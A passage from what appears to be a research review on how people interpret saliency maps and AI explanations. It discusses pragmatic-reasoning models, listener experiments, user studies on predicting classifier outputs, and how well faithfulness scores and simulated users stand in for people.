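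The first premise is too strong. A smoke alarm doesn't choose to stay silent for anyone's benefit, but its silence is good evidence that there is no smoke, provided it would have sounded if there were. Likewise, a blank corner is evidence that the corner didn't matter if the method would have marked a corner that did. The covering method would have marked a single copy of the scanner's mark, but it misses the mark when there are two copies. Developers can measure how often a method fails in this way by testing it on classifiers they have built to rely on a known feature.

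Some inferences do need a speaker who has considered the listener. Suppose our birdwatcher wonders why the program didn't answer "house finch" and sees a map that highlights the bird's streaked breast. If she assumes the map answers her question, she will conclude that the streaks distinguish a sparrow from a finch. A person who knew her question might well have picked the breast for that reason. But even a reliable method can't justify her conclusion if it explains only the sparrow score, because her question wasn't part of its input.

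Designers of these displays have an audience in mind, but this is a weak objection to the second premise because they usually choose the method and colours once, for every picture. Their choice can't explain why one region of a particular X-ray is red and another is blank. A better objection is that some explainers compare alternatives for each picture, as in Bayesian Teaching and the bird descriptions of Teneggi and colleagues. For these, the question is what kind of listener they model.

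### Levels of explainer

*Pragmatic AI Explanations* (Feng and Tan, 2022) uses the rational speech act model to sort explainers by the listener they plan for. A level-0 speaker plans for a literal listener, and a level-1 speaker plans for a pragmatic one. In the earlier mushroom example, a level-0 speaker who means class A points to the violet cap 55% of the time. A level-1 speaker does so 70% of the time, because she expects her listener to take pointing to the ring around the stem as a hint that she means class B.

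Feng and Tan argued that the explainers of the time resembled level-0 speakers and so were not pragmatic. They call the resemblance loose, and it overstates what a method like Grad-CAM does, since Grad-CAM doesn't compare possible messages for any listener. They also point out that a level-0 explainer can happen to give the same explanation as a level-1 explainer, but it would not in the X-ray example. A level-1 explainer would predict that the doctor would read the blank corners as irrelevant, so it would mark them or add a sentence about the printing.

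The system Teneggi and colleagues built in 2025 is closer to level 1, because its simulated listener learns the explainer's habits. A person seeing her first explanation hasn't learned those habits, so planning for a listener who understands the speaker's choices helps only if she can work out those choices by reasoning.

Feng and Tan also found untested assumptions about viewers in the colour scale. Displays of LIME's attributions often use blue for parts that support the output, red for parts that count against it, and darker shades for stronger effects. The designer assumes that viewers can tell the colours apart, give each its intended meaning, and match shades to numbers correctly. Colour blindness or cultural background can make any of these assumptions false. A viewer who has learned from other heat maps that red marks the most important evidence would read this scale backwards.

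They propose showing different groups of users different scales, recording the responses, and gradually settling on the best scale for each user. This would address mistakes about colours, but the doctor could still misunderstand the blank corners even after reading every colour correctly.

Feng and Tan's other example is e-SNLI, a dataset in which people highlighted the words that mattered most for a label and wrote explanations. Developers then used it to train programs to explain themselves. Feng and Tan object that these people wrote for readers who would assume the writer was human, whereas readers of a program's explanation know that it comes from a program and may interpret it differently. They suggest asking people to write as if the reader believed an AI system was speaking, perhaps through an interface that lets them play the part of the system. The writers would then need to know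 how readers treat an AI system, which was largely guesswork in 2022.

Feng and Tan consider the shortcut of letting users believe that the explanations come from a person, but reject it because users who discovered the deception could react disastrously.

Feng and Tan are also unsure about the foundations of their approach. The rational speech act model usually assumes that speaker and listener agree on which messages are true in which states of the world. This assumption is reasonable in a game with three coloured shapes but less so between two people with different private knowledge, and Feng and Tan say nobody can be certain it holds at all between a person and an AI system. The explainer can only approximate the person's understanding, and the size of the error is hard to measure. Feng and Tan therefore leave open whether a separate model of pragmatic reasoning is worth having, since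 one could instead learn directly which explanations people understand.

Simulations give some support to this doubt. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, paired artificial speakers and listeners in a game where the listener had to pick one of five pictures from a message about colour, shape or both. The speakers knew exactly what every word meant. The listeners had learned the words from examples and sometimes got them wrong. The table shows how often the listener picked the right picture:

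| | Speaker plans for a literal listener | Speaker plans for a pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | 85.5% | 80.5% |
| Pragmatic listener | 85.6% | 81.2% |

Naszádi and colleagues found that both listeners did better with the speaker who planned for a literal listener, although they had expected communication to work best when both sides reasoned to the same depth. That speaker sent longer messages, and the extra words helped listeners whose vocabulary was imperfect. Pragmatic reasoning by the listener added less than one percentage point of accuracy, but listeners who took the speaker's reasoning into account while learning the words ended up about 4 points more accurate. These are small artificial worlds, but the results suggest that explicit messages help more than pragmatic reasoning when the two sides don't fully share a vocabulary, as is often the case for viewers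 of saliency maps.

### How pragmatically people listen

This matters for maps only if people reason about why a speaker chose one message over another. The best-known evidence that they do is Frank and Goodman's 2012 experiment with reference games, in which the predictions of the rational speech act model had a correlation of 0.99 with people's choices. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, examined the trials behind that figure. In about a third of them, the word fitted only one object, so listeners didn't need pragmatic reasoning. In about 40%, such reasoning could not have helped. Only about 17% were trials in which a pragmatic listener would favour one object and a literal listener would not.

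Sikos and colleagues ran three new online experiments and compared the rational speech act model with a literal listener, a simpler model based on which objects a word fits and which objects people tend to pick when they can't make out the word. In the first experiment, the literal listener's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with people's choices, slightly but reliably better than the rational speech act model's 0.87. People showed signs of pragmatic reasoning in two of 24 conditions.

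Both of those conditions involved colour words. Suppose the objects are a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. A pragmatic listener should take both "blue" and "boot" to mean the blue boot, since a speaker could use "mitt" or "green" for the other two. In the third experiment, which told participants they had to help disarm a bomb, 61% chose the blue boot after "blue" but only 37% did after "boot". The average is 49%, about what literal guessing would produce. The bomb story made the task more engaging but didn't make people more pragmatic. Sikos and colleagues suggest that listeners expect a noun and think harder when they hear an adjective instead, an effect neither model would predict.

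People were much better at the speaker's side of the game. When one word was more informative than the other, they chose it 97% of the time if it named a shape and 89% if it named a colour. This is relevant to Feng and Tan's worry about human-written explanations, because their writers may leave out what they expect readers to infer, and many readers won't infer it.

The experiments by Sikos and colleagues probably understate what people can do, because each participant saw only one trial and typically spent 12 seconds on it. In a doctoral dissertation on these games, Mayn found that pragmatic inference correlated with reasoning ability and with skill at understanding other people's thoughts, but not with working memory. Some viewers of a map may therefore read a lot into its blank regions, while others read nothing into them.

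Literal viewers avoid some mistakes but not all. The birdwatcher reasons pragmatically when she assumes that the map answers her unspoken question, so a literal viewer wouldn't make her mistake. The doctor could make hers by reading either pragmatically or literally. If the legend beside the X-ray reads "importance", a literal viewer will also take a blank corner to mean that the printing there had no importance.

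### The same message from ChatGPT

Listeners stop drawing some inferences when they doubt that the speaker chose her words for a reason. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews experiments in which people followed spoken instructions such as "pick up the tall cup". People normally look at the tall cup sooner if there is also a short one, because they take "tall" to mark a contrast. This effect disappeared when the experimenters introduced the speaker as having an impairment that affected language and social skills, and the speaker also misnamed objects and gave redundant descriptions. A later study did not detect the effect when the speaker gave poor descriptions, even without that introduction. Similarly, a viewer who at first expects saliency maps to make sense might stop drawing some inferences from them after seeing a few odd ones.

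Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, tested how people interpret messages they think come from ChatGPT. Forty participants saw three objects and a one-word message, and divided 100 points among the objects according to how likely ChatGPT was to mean each one. In a typical case, "red" fitted a red square and a red circle. The rules allowed the message "circle" but not "square", so a pragmatic listener should favour the red square, while a purely literal one would give it 50 points.

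Mayn and colleagues compared the results with those of an earlier study, in which participants believed that the same kind of message came from an adult or a four-year-old child:

| Supposed speaker | Average points for the object a pragmatic listener favours | Participants who explained their choice by the message not sent |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 70.8 | 17 of 40 |
| ChatGPT | 60.4 | 11 of 40 |
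| Four-year-old | 56.8 | 6 of 40 |

People departed from a literal reading about half as much when the speaker was ChatGPT as when it was an adult. Yet when Mayn and colleagues later explained the reasoning and asked how likely ChatGPT was to be capable of it, people answered 4.05 out of 5 on average. Most of those who gave the top rating had stayed close to a literal reading in the game.

This mismatch has two plausible explanations. Some participants may not have solved the puzzle themselves, and only considered ChatGPT's ability once they had heard the solution. Others may have thought that ChatGPT could choose the most helpful word but wouldn't necessarily do so. The paper's title refers to the second explanation, which also fits an earlier finding that Mayn and colleagues cite. In a 2023 experiment by Peña and others, people took a computer's point of view into account less than a person's,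 but the difference disappeared when the experimenters stressed that the computer was a partner with a shared goal.

The comparison with an adult speaker is weakened because those participants came from an earlier study and people weren't randomly assigned to the three speakers. The people in the ChatGPT group had little experience with it, and the version they read about, ChatGPT 3.5, was already dated. The size of the gap may well have changed since.

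A similar experiment could test how people read saliency maps. Every participant would see the same map of an X-ray. Half would read that a program had computed it by a fixed formula, and half that a radiologist had picked it from several maps to answer their question. If the second group were more confident that the blank corners didn't matter, the difference in confidence would measure how much people infer from believing that someone chose the map for them.

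### Incomplete alerts about drones

A newer experiment found that people were very willing to fill in what a machine's messages left out. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 people monitor four simulated drones with the help of a voice assistant. The assistant's alerts described the drones rather than explaining a model's output, and they are relevant here only because they were deliberately incomplete.

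The screen showed 24 changing numbers, six for each drone, and participants had to click on any number that crossed a danger threshold. Each of the 20 scenes lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. A briefing beforehand covered either 75% or 30% of the problems. For about half of the participants, the assistant announced every problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time. For the rest, the assistant was a planning program that Das, Duff and colleagues had developed from the rational speech act model. If a participant already knew from the briefing that drone 3's battery would fail, the planner might just say "battery low" and use the time it saved for another alert.

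After these incomplete alerts, participants' first clicks were right 92.7% of the time. Das and colleagues calculate that someone relying on the words alone would have been right 29.0% of the time. Measured from the start of the alert, people also clicked about half a second sooner than they did with full alerts. The incomplete alerts were 1.1 seconds shorter, but people took 0.6 seconds longer to click after the alert ended.

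Inference explains only part of the gap between 92.7% and 29.0%. A participant who heard "battery low" could look at the four battery readings and click on the one below the threshold. Das and colleagues therefore controlled for the displayed value when testing whether participants favoured the readings they had expected to become critical. Those readings had 58% higher odds of receiving the first click. That would raise an even chance to about 61%, a real effect but much smaller than the gap suggests.

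The result also doesn't show that people reasoned about the assistant's choice of words. Das and colleagues use "pragmatic comprehension" to mean any use of context and prior knowledge to work out what a speaker meant. But the literal listener in the formal models has prior knowledge too. If he expects drone 3's battery to fail and hears "battery low", he will pick drone 3 without asking why the assistant omitted the number. An experiment could separate the two kinds of listener by giving participants equally good reasons to suspect drones 2 and 3, but telling them that the assistant knew only of their reasons for suspecting drone 3. Only a listener who considered what the assistant took for granted would then favour drone 3 after hearing just "battery low".

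The planner did help people to catch more problems overall:

| Problems that participants caught | With the planner | With full alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Scenes with a thorough briefing | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Scenes with a thin briefing | 86.0% | 74.5% |

The gain came almost entirely from scenes with a thin briefing, and the 3-point difference after a thorough briefing could easily be chance. The model behind the planner had instead predicted the largest gain for the best-informed people, since they can best fill in what an alert omits.

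This is probably because the planner chose better problems to announce. It announced 94.1% of the problems missing from the briefing, compared with 38.3% for the other assistant. It also announced 83.2% of the problems that arose late in a scene, when the other assistant had run out of time and announced none. Across all the scenes, the planner gave only nine more alerts than the other assistant (49 versus 40), although a short alert could cover more than one problem. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of shorter wording from the effects of selection and timing. Testing a third assistant that gave full alerts but started with the problems missing from the briefing would show how much the incomplete wording contributed.

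The ChatGPT study and the drone study are compatible because they set up the relationship with the machine differently. Participants in the drone study worked with the assistant on a mission and knew it had received the same briefing, while those in the ChatGPT study were told only that it had produced the words. The drone participants made use of the assistant's incomplete alerts without rating it as more competent or trustworthy with the planner than with full alerts. A shared task and shared information may therefore matter more than an impression of intelligence.

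The planner had a correct model of what each participant knew because the experimenters had written the briefing, but an explainer for an image classifier usually has to estimate what a viewer already believes about the classifier. The drone study also measured success mainly by clicks. When participants reported afterwards which readings had become critical, those who had worked with the planner were no more accurate than the others. This matters little for an alert, which is meant to get someone to act, but an explanation is meant to make the viewer's beliefs more accurate.

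## Whether saliency maps help people predict and check a model

Asking a viewer to predict what a model will do is the most direct test of whether an explanation has improved her beliefs about the model. Several research groups ran such experiments between 2020 and 2022, with mostly disappointing results for saliency maps. Four studies from 2026 sound more encouraging, but none asked people to predict a model's output or catch its errors.

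### What each measure shows

| Measure | What the person does | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Says what the model answered for an input | She can anticipate the model in such cases | Whether she learned this from the explanation or just knew the right answer |
| Predicting on changed inputs | Says what the model would answer if the input were different | She learned something that carries over to new cases | How far it carries |
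| Spotting errors | Accepts or rejects the model's answer | She knows when to distrust it | Whether she knows why it fails |
| Making decisions | Does a task with the model's help | The explanation is useful for that task | Whether she understands the model |
| Rating the explanation | Fills in a questionnaire | She likes or trusts it | Whether her trust is justified |

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested written explanations on inputs other than the ones they described, because an explanation can reveal the model's output for its own input. If a language model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it then answers "no", the explanation is misleading, even though the first answer was correct.

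As in the Bayesian Teaching experiment, the result of an error-spotting test depends heavily on how many errors the experimenter includes. Suppose a model is right with probability $a$, and an explanation leads the viewer to reject a share $h$ of its wrong answers and a share $f$ of its right ones. Compared with accepting everything, the change in the share of cases she judges correctly is

$$(1-a)\,h - a\,f$$

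With $h$ at 40% and $f$ at 15%, she gains 12.5 points if the model is right half the time but loses 4 points if it is right 80% of the time, even though the explanation and her reaction to it are the same.

### Predicting the output

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports an online study with 64 people. Participants looked at photographs that a classifier had processed, with or without saliency maps, and then predicted whether it would recognise an object in a new photograph. Those who had seen maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who hadn't. The maps helped people notice features that the classifier responded to, but this did little to help them predict its results on new photographs. That makes sense, because a map that highlights a horse's legs doesn't show how much of the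 legs must be visible, or whether the head would have been enough.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested two kinds of prediction separately, using models that classified film reviews and rows of census data. In one test, students predicted a model's outputs before and after studying explanations of other cases, and saw no explanations during the test. In the other, they saw an input with its output and explanation, then predicted the model's output for an altered version. Across more than 2,000 responses and five explanation methods, Hase and Bansal found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME improved predictions for the census data by about 11 percentage points, and a method based on typical examples helped with altered inputs.

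LIME may have done better on the census data because every row has the same few features. A viewer who learns that higher education pushes the output towards "high income" can apply this to the next row. But the next film review will probably contain different words, and the next photograph will have different pixels, so she has to work out for herself what the highlighted parts have in common.

The largest of these studies, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), had 1,150 participants. They saw photographs with a classifier's answers and saliency maps, then predicted its answers to new photographs without maps. The maps helped when the classifier told huskies from wolves with a bias towards the background, and when it sorted leaves that most people can't identify, though some methods helped more than others. They didn't help when the task concerned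 the failures of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

The theory of projection could explain this pattern. People expect a classifier to use the animal, so they learn something new from a map that highlights snow. They can describe the highlighted area in one word and look for it in the next photograph. With unfamiliar leaves, a map can direct people to a part they would not have thought to compare. But when a classifier confuses two similar objects, its maps may highlight the same object whether the classification is right or wrong. Colin and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

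### Predicting on changed inputs

Chen and colleagues studied written explanations, but they worked out the measurement in more detail than anyone has for maps. A language model writes a set of new questions related to an explanation. People then say what they would expect the explained model to answer, or that the explanation doesn't settle the matter. With $C^*$ for the questions it does settle, $h(x')$ for the answer people expect and $o(x')$ for the model's actual answer, the precision of the explanation is

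$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o(x')]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A second measure, generality, is one minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions. "Humans do not eat meat" bears on more varied questions than "Muslims do not eat pork", so it is more general, whether or not it helps anyone predict the model correctly. In the data, generality and precision were almost unrelated.

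In one example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to agree that pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no". On yes-or-no questions of this kind, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an average precision of 79.8%.

That number doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because no group predicted the answers without them. The two models answered 75.9% of the original questions correctly, so a reader who ignored the explanations and assumed that the models were right might have done nearly as well, though the new questions could be easier or harder than the originals. The content of the explanations did matter. When Chen and colleagues made a model explain the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

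A similar test for saliency maps would show the viewer a map of one photograph and then ask them to predict the classifier's output for an edited copy. If the map highlights a husky's eyes, for example, the viewer would predict whether the classifier would still label the photograph "husky" with the eyes covered. The usual faithfulness tests run the classifier on such edited images, but here a person would have to predict the result from the map's colours alone.

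### Catching errors and making decisions

People often see a model's answer and only need to decide whether to rely on it. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked people to guess the ages of faces in photographs. Seeing a model's guess made people more accurate. Adding a saliency map had no significant effect on their accuracy or their trust in the model, whether the map came from an accurate model, an inaccurate one or a random process.

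A saliency map of a face is badly suited to this decision. If the model guesses 44 and the viewer thinks 34, she needs evidence about which guess is closer. Highlighted skin around the eyes is consistent with both ages, so the map gives her no reason to revise her guess. The random maps are a useful control because they show that participants either didn't notice or didn't care when a map was unrelated to the photograph.

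In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to accept or reject a classifier's label for a photograph. They report that attribution maps helped no more than similar photographs from the training data. On a harder task with dog breeds, people who saw maps did worse than the classifier alone. The formula above shows how this can happen even if the maps help people find some errors. When the classifier is accurate, wrongly rejecting a few correct labels is enough to cancel the benefit.

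Similar photographs let a viewer check the model's label by comparison. If the label is "malamute" and the examples clearly show a different-looking dog, she can see the mismatch without knowing anything about malamutes. A saliency map shows only the photograph being classified, so she has to remember what a malamute looks like to make the same comparison.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested Grad-CAM and three classifiers designed to explain themselves, with nearly 1,000 participants. In one task, people saw explanations for several possible classes and picked the correct one. In another, they judged how convincing the explanation for a single prediction was. People tended to trust the explanations even when the prediction was wrong. For example, a map that neatly outlines a bird can look convincing whichever species the model predicts. The explanations also weren't distinct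 enough for people to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

### Faults that nobody suspects

The developer who suspected a garden feeder learned a lot from one saliency map because she already had a specific alternative in mind. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens without such a suspicion. They planted misleading cues in training data, trained models that verifiably relied on those cues, and tested whether three types of explanation would reveal this reliance. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was not a visible object, such as a blurred background, which has no outline for a map to highlight.

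They also found that attribution maps sometimes indicated that a model relied on a cue it did not use. This makes the maps weaker evidence even for someone who suspects the right cue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that maps highlight the feeder for 90% of the models that rely on it and 60% of those that don't. Seeing the feeder highlighted then multiplies the odds that the model relies on it by only 1.5, which would raise a developer's estimate from 50% to 60%.

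This is consistent with the success of maps in the study by Colin and colleagues. Their participants saw a series of examples with a recurring background cue that was easy to see and name. A developer with a new model can't be sure that such a cue exists, and may have thousands of maps to look through.

### Guessing which class a map explains

One of the 2026 experiments comes close to playing a reference game with saliency maps. *Disentangling Hallucinations* deals with models such as CLIP, which represent pictures and phrases as lists of numbers and score a phrase by how well its list lines up with the picture's. If someone asks for a map of "cat" on a photograph of a dog, the ordinary map often highlights the dog. The lists for related words overlap, and the map for one word therefore contains a fainter copy of the map for the other. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the maps for two words, and $\theta$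 is the angle between the words' lists treated as directions,

$$V_B = \cos\theta \; V_A + \text{the part specific to } B$$

Across all pairs of 1,000 ImageNet class names, $\cos\theta$ averaged 0.59 and was never zero. The proposed correction removes the shared part from the word's list before a program computes the map. With a single alternative $A$, the corrected map for $B$ is proportional to $V_B - \cos\theta\,V_A$, a contrastive map that gives the foil $A$ more weight the more it resembles $B$.

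The 200 participants each judged 30 maps, plus one as an attention check. For each map, they chose one of two objects in the photograph or "none of them", without knowing which word had produced the map. In this experiment, the explainer removed alternatives drawn from a list of only three objects, those two and one that was absent. It therefore had almost exact information about the relevant alternatives, which is seldom available for an ordinary viewer.

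The correction significantly improved people's accuracy across five attribution methods. Judging by the published test statistics, it accounted for about 7% of the variation in accuracy after setting aside differences between methods. The choice of method accounted for about 15%. This is good evidence that a map becomes more informative about its class when the explainer considers the alternatives.

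In normal use, however, viewers already know the class because they typed it or can read it beside the picture. Participants who recognised a map as the "horse" map had not learned whether CLIP would score "horse" or "dog" higher for that photograph.

Whether the uncorrected maps were wrong is also debatable. CLIP's score for "cat" on a picture of a dog contains the same shared part as the map, so the dog does contribute to that score, and an uncorrected map that highlights the dog is faithful to it. The corrected map shows what supports "cat" beyond what "cat" and "dog" have in common. In tests that hid or revealed pixels and measured CLIP's original scores, the corrected maps did about as well as the uncorrected ones or better. The correction may therefore do little harm to maps for objects that are present, but the uncorrected map is more useful to a developer who wants to know why "cat"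 scored so highly on a dog.

### Do ratings predict performance?

Hase and Bansal collected ratings alongside predictions and did not find that ratings predicted how helpful an explanation was, though most studies that report user satisfaction rely on the assumption that a well-liked explanation is probably helpful. Chen and colleagues asked people to rate how plausible the written explanations were, and found a correlation of 0.012 between these ratings and precision for different explanations of the same answer. Different people's ratings had a correlation of 0.388 with each other, so the ratings weren't just noise.

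The true correlation could be somewhat stronger than 0.012. Each explanation of a yes-or-no answer came with about ten new questions, but people could use fewer than 60% of them. With six usable questions, an explanation whose real precision is 80% will often score 67% or 100% by chance, and such errors pull the measured correlation towards zero. Even so, the result doesn't support using plausibility as a substitute for a prediction test.

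The ratings in a 2026 study seem to have followed appearance. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared simple gradient maps from three versions of a classifier. One had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which uses slightly altered pictures chosen to cause errors. The third combined adversarial training with a step that smooths the network's internal patterns. Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision rated maps for 20 photographs, without knowing which version had produced each one. The figures for accuracy, concentration and faithfulness come from CIFAR-10, one of the two picture collections in the study:

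| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient information to understand the decision" (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| "I trust the model's classification" (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Concentration of the map on few pixels (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness score (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

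The students put the least trust in the most accurate classifier. Adversarial training makes classifiers much more resistant to deliberately altered pictures, so trusting the other two would be reasonable where such attacks are likely, but a gradient map doesn't show that resistance. The faithfulness scores barely differ, while the maps become much more concentrated as the ratings rise. Students called the first set of maps "too noisy" and praised the third because it "better matches the object".

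Bhusal and colleagues link the higher ratings to greater stability, meaning that the maps change less when the picture or the output changes slightly. Participants could not observe this because they saw only one map per photograph from each classifier. The ordinary classifier scored best on one of the two stability measures but still received the lowest ratings. A noisy map may also accurately show that a classifier responds to scattered pixels, in which case a student who found the map unsatisfying had learned something true about the classifier.

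People who know the subject can still be wrong about what a map ought to show. Most of the 33 people who marked paintings and ranked maps for *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* had basic knowledge of art history. Their rankings largely agreed for concrete things such as a snake or flowers (0.71 and 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1), but agreement was low for "lustful". Many participants also marked two other women when asked to mark the Virgin Mary in a painting by Botticelli. A map that highlighted only Mary would have matched these markings less well than a map that highlighted all three women.

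The same study shows why a low-ranked map may reflect the model more accurately than a higher-ranked one. Several methods gave weak or inconsistent maps for "thief" in a crucifixion scene, and the paper suggests that CLIP has no stable representation of a thief in such pictures. If so, a clear outline of both thieves would have misled viewers about the model, though it would have pleased them.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* is a partial exception to this pattern, because the correction raised people's accuracy, confidence and trust together. But the correction accounted for only about 2% of the variation in confidence, compared with 7% for accuracy, so people hardly noticed that they were doing better. Trust rose about as much as accuracy, but people rated it after learning the right answer, when those who had guessed correctly would naturally think that the map had worked.

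### Do automatic scores predict performance?

Automatic faithfulness scores appear to be a poor substitute for user studies, though they cost almost nothing. Nguyen and colleagues found that these scores correlated poorly with how well people and the classifier performed together. Colin and colleagues also found that faithfulness was a poor guide to how much a method helped people.

A newer comparison points the same way, although its authors interpret it differently. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, introduce saliency maps built from named concepts such as "yellow beak". In their user study, 58 people saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five concepts belonging to the same class, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They compared their method with two earlier ones, ACE and MCD. For the same classifier, they also revealed or hid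 concepts in order of importance and measured the effect on its output:

| | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| People chose the right match | 58.5% | 34.3% | 72.1% |
| Concepts that people found recognisable | 49.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Score when revealing concepts (higher is better) | 44.9 | 48.2 | 51.2 |
| Score when hiding concepts (lower is better) | 10.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

ConEx came first in every row, and Elisha and colleagues take this as evidence that faithful explanations are also easier to understand. But of the two older methods, MCD was more faithful than ACE on both automatic tests, yet people were much worse at matching its concepts. MCD's concepts did seem more recognisable than ACE's, though that difference could easily be chance. With only three methods, the study can't establish a general relationship in either direction.

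Success at the matching task is little evidence that viewers understand the classifier, because a person can match a highlighted beak to other beaks without knowing whether beaks affect the output. It does show that they understand what a highlight refers to, which they need before they can learn anything from it. A prediction test would still be needed to show whether they can anticipate the classifier's output.

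Faithfulness scores don't account for the viewer, so they can't show whether she could tell the maps for two species apart. They can still rule out maps that misrepresent the model, and they may predict viewers' performance better among maps that viewers already know how to read.

### Simulated users

The remaining shortcut is to replace participants with a program that reads the explanation and makes the predictions. Chen and colleagues checked two language models against people one judgment at a time. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

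$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree 75% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.5.

| Task of the explained model | Two people | GPT-4 and a person | GPT-3.5 and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes-or-no questions | 0.504 | 0.486 | 0.339 |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 0.265 | 0.296 | 0.058 |

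GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. But on the second task people agreed only slightly more than chance, so matching them is a low standard. Chen and colleagues still used GPT-4 in place of people for all their main results on that task. They report that explanations were more precise on the second task (89.0%) than on the yes-or-no questions (79.8%), even though the explained models performed worse on it. They conclude that easier tasks don't guarantee more precise explanations. Some of the difference may arise because GPT-4 made the predictions on the second task and people made them on the yes-or-no questions.

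The people in this comparison also had to pass a qualifying test and judge whether the explanation logically implied an answer, using common knowledge only to fill gaps. This was a sensible way to reduce disagreement over cases such as whether an explanation about monkeys' lifespans implies anything about turtles, but it trained people to behave rather like the literal listener in the formal models. An ordinary reader might project her own opinions, draw conclusions from what the explanation left out, or stop reading halfway, so GPT-4's agreement with instructed judges doesn't show that it would imitate such a reader.

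There is less evidence for saliency maps. In Kenny and colleagues' comparison with people, the newer language models read attributions as numbers, not as a coloured map. In the bird study, the simulated listener read lists of claims, and it preferred the wrong explainer for all three species that its developers discussed.

Agreement with people on individual answers is a weak test of a simulated user, because researchers usually want to know how much difference an explanation makes. That difference was 5.6 points in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues. A simulated user that matched people's answers 90% of the time could still show no difference, or one in the wrong direction, if the disagreements fell unevenly between the groups with and without the explanation. A better test would run the simulated user through an experiment that people have already done, with and without the explanation,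 and compare its gain with theirs. The test should include meaningless maps, because people guessing ages did no better with real maps than with random ones. A simulated user that extracts useful information from the real maps would be a poor guide to what those people can learn.

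## Fitting an explanation to an individual

An average gain of a few points can hide large differences between viewers, since a map that helps one person may mislead another who starts with different beliefs. Several research groups have tried to build explainers that adapt to the viewer. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) illustrates the idea with three housemates whose floor is wet because it rained overnight and the roof has a hole. Bob knows about the hole but didn't notice the rain, so Mary tells him that it rained. Tom noticed the rain but doesn't know about the hole, so she tells him about it. If she had swapped the two answers, neither man would have learned why the floor was wet.

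### Everyone, a group or one person

| Adapting to | What the explainer must know | How it can learn this |
|---|---|---|
| People in general | How most people read a display and which mistakes they tend to make | Experiments with other people |
| A group, such as clinicians | The vocabulary, training and standards that members share | Written guidelines, or other members' past answers |
| One person | What she believes, expects and finds difficult | Her questions, her past answers, or her results with different displays |

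Replacing coloured words with bars, as Schuff and colleagues did, adapts a display to people in general. Explanations can also be adapted to a group, whose members may share a foil as well as a vocabulary. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues cite a finding by Jacobs and others that clinicians would prefer a program to explain why its choice differs from established guidelines. In that case, the guidelines are the foil for every clinician. The simulated doctor and patient listeners of Teneggi and colleagues also represented groups.

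The most direct way to fit an explanation to one person is to ask them what they find relevant. In *Selective Explanations* (Lai et al., 2023), participants judged whether texts were positive or negative with a program's help. Beforehand, each participant gave open-ended input or critiques, which were used to train a model of what that participant would consider relevant. This model then selected which parts of the program's explanations to show.

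Letting people ask questions works less well when they don't know what to ask. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a pilot study in which lay users often struggled to formulate questions about a plan. The paper's system therefore suggests several questions at each step for users to pick from.

### Correcting the viewer's model

Research on automated planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions, has a precise account of what it means to adapt to someone's beliefs. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, assume that a robot's plan looks odd to a person because her model of the situation differs from the robot's. "Model" here means a description of the world and of what each action does. An explanation is a set of corrections $E$ to her model $M_H$, after which the robot's plan $\pi_R$ should cost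 no more than any alternative:

$$C_{M_H+E}(\pi_R) = \min_{\pi}\, C_{M_H+E}(\pi)$$

Here $C$ is the cost of a plan under the corrected model. The preferred explanation is the smallest set of corrections that achieves this.

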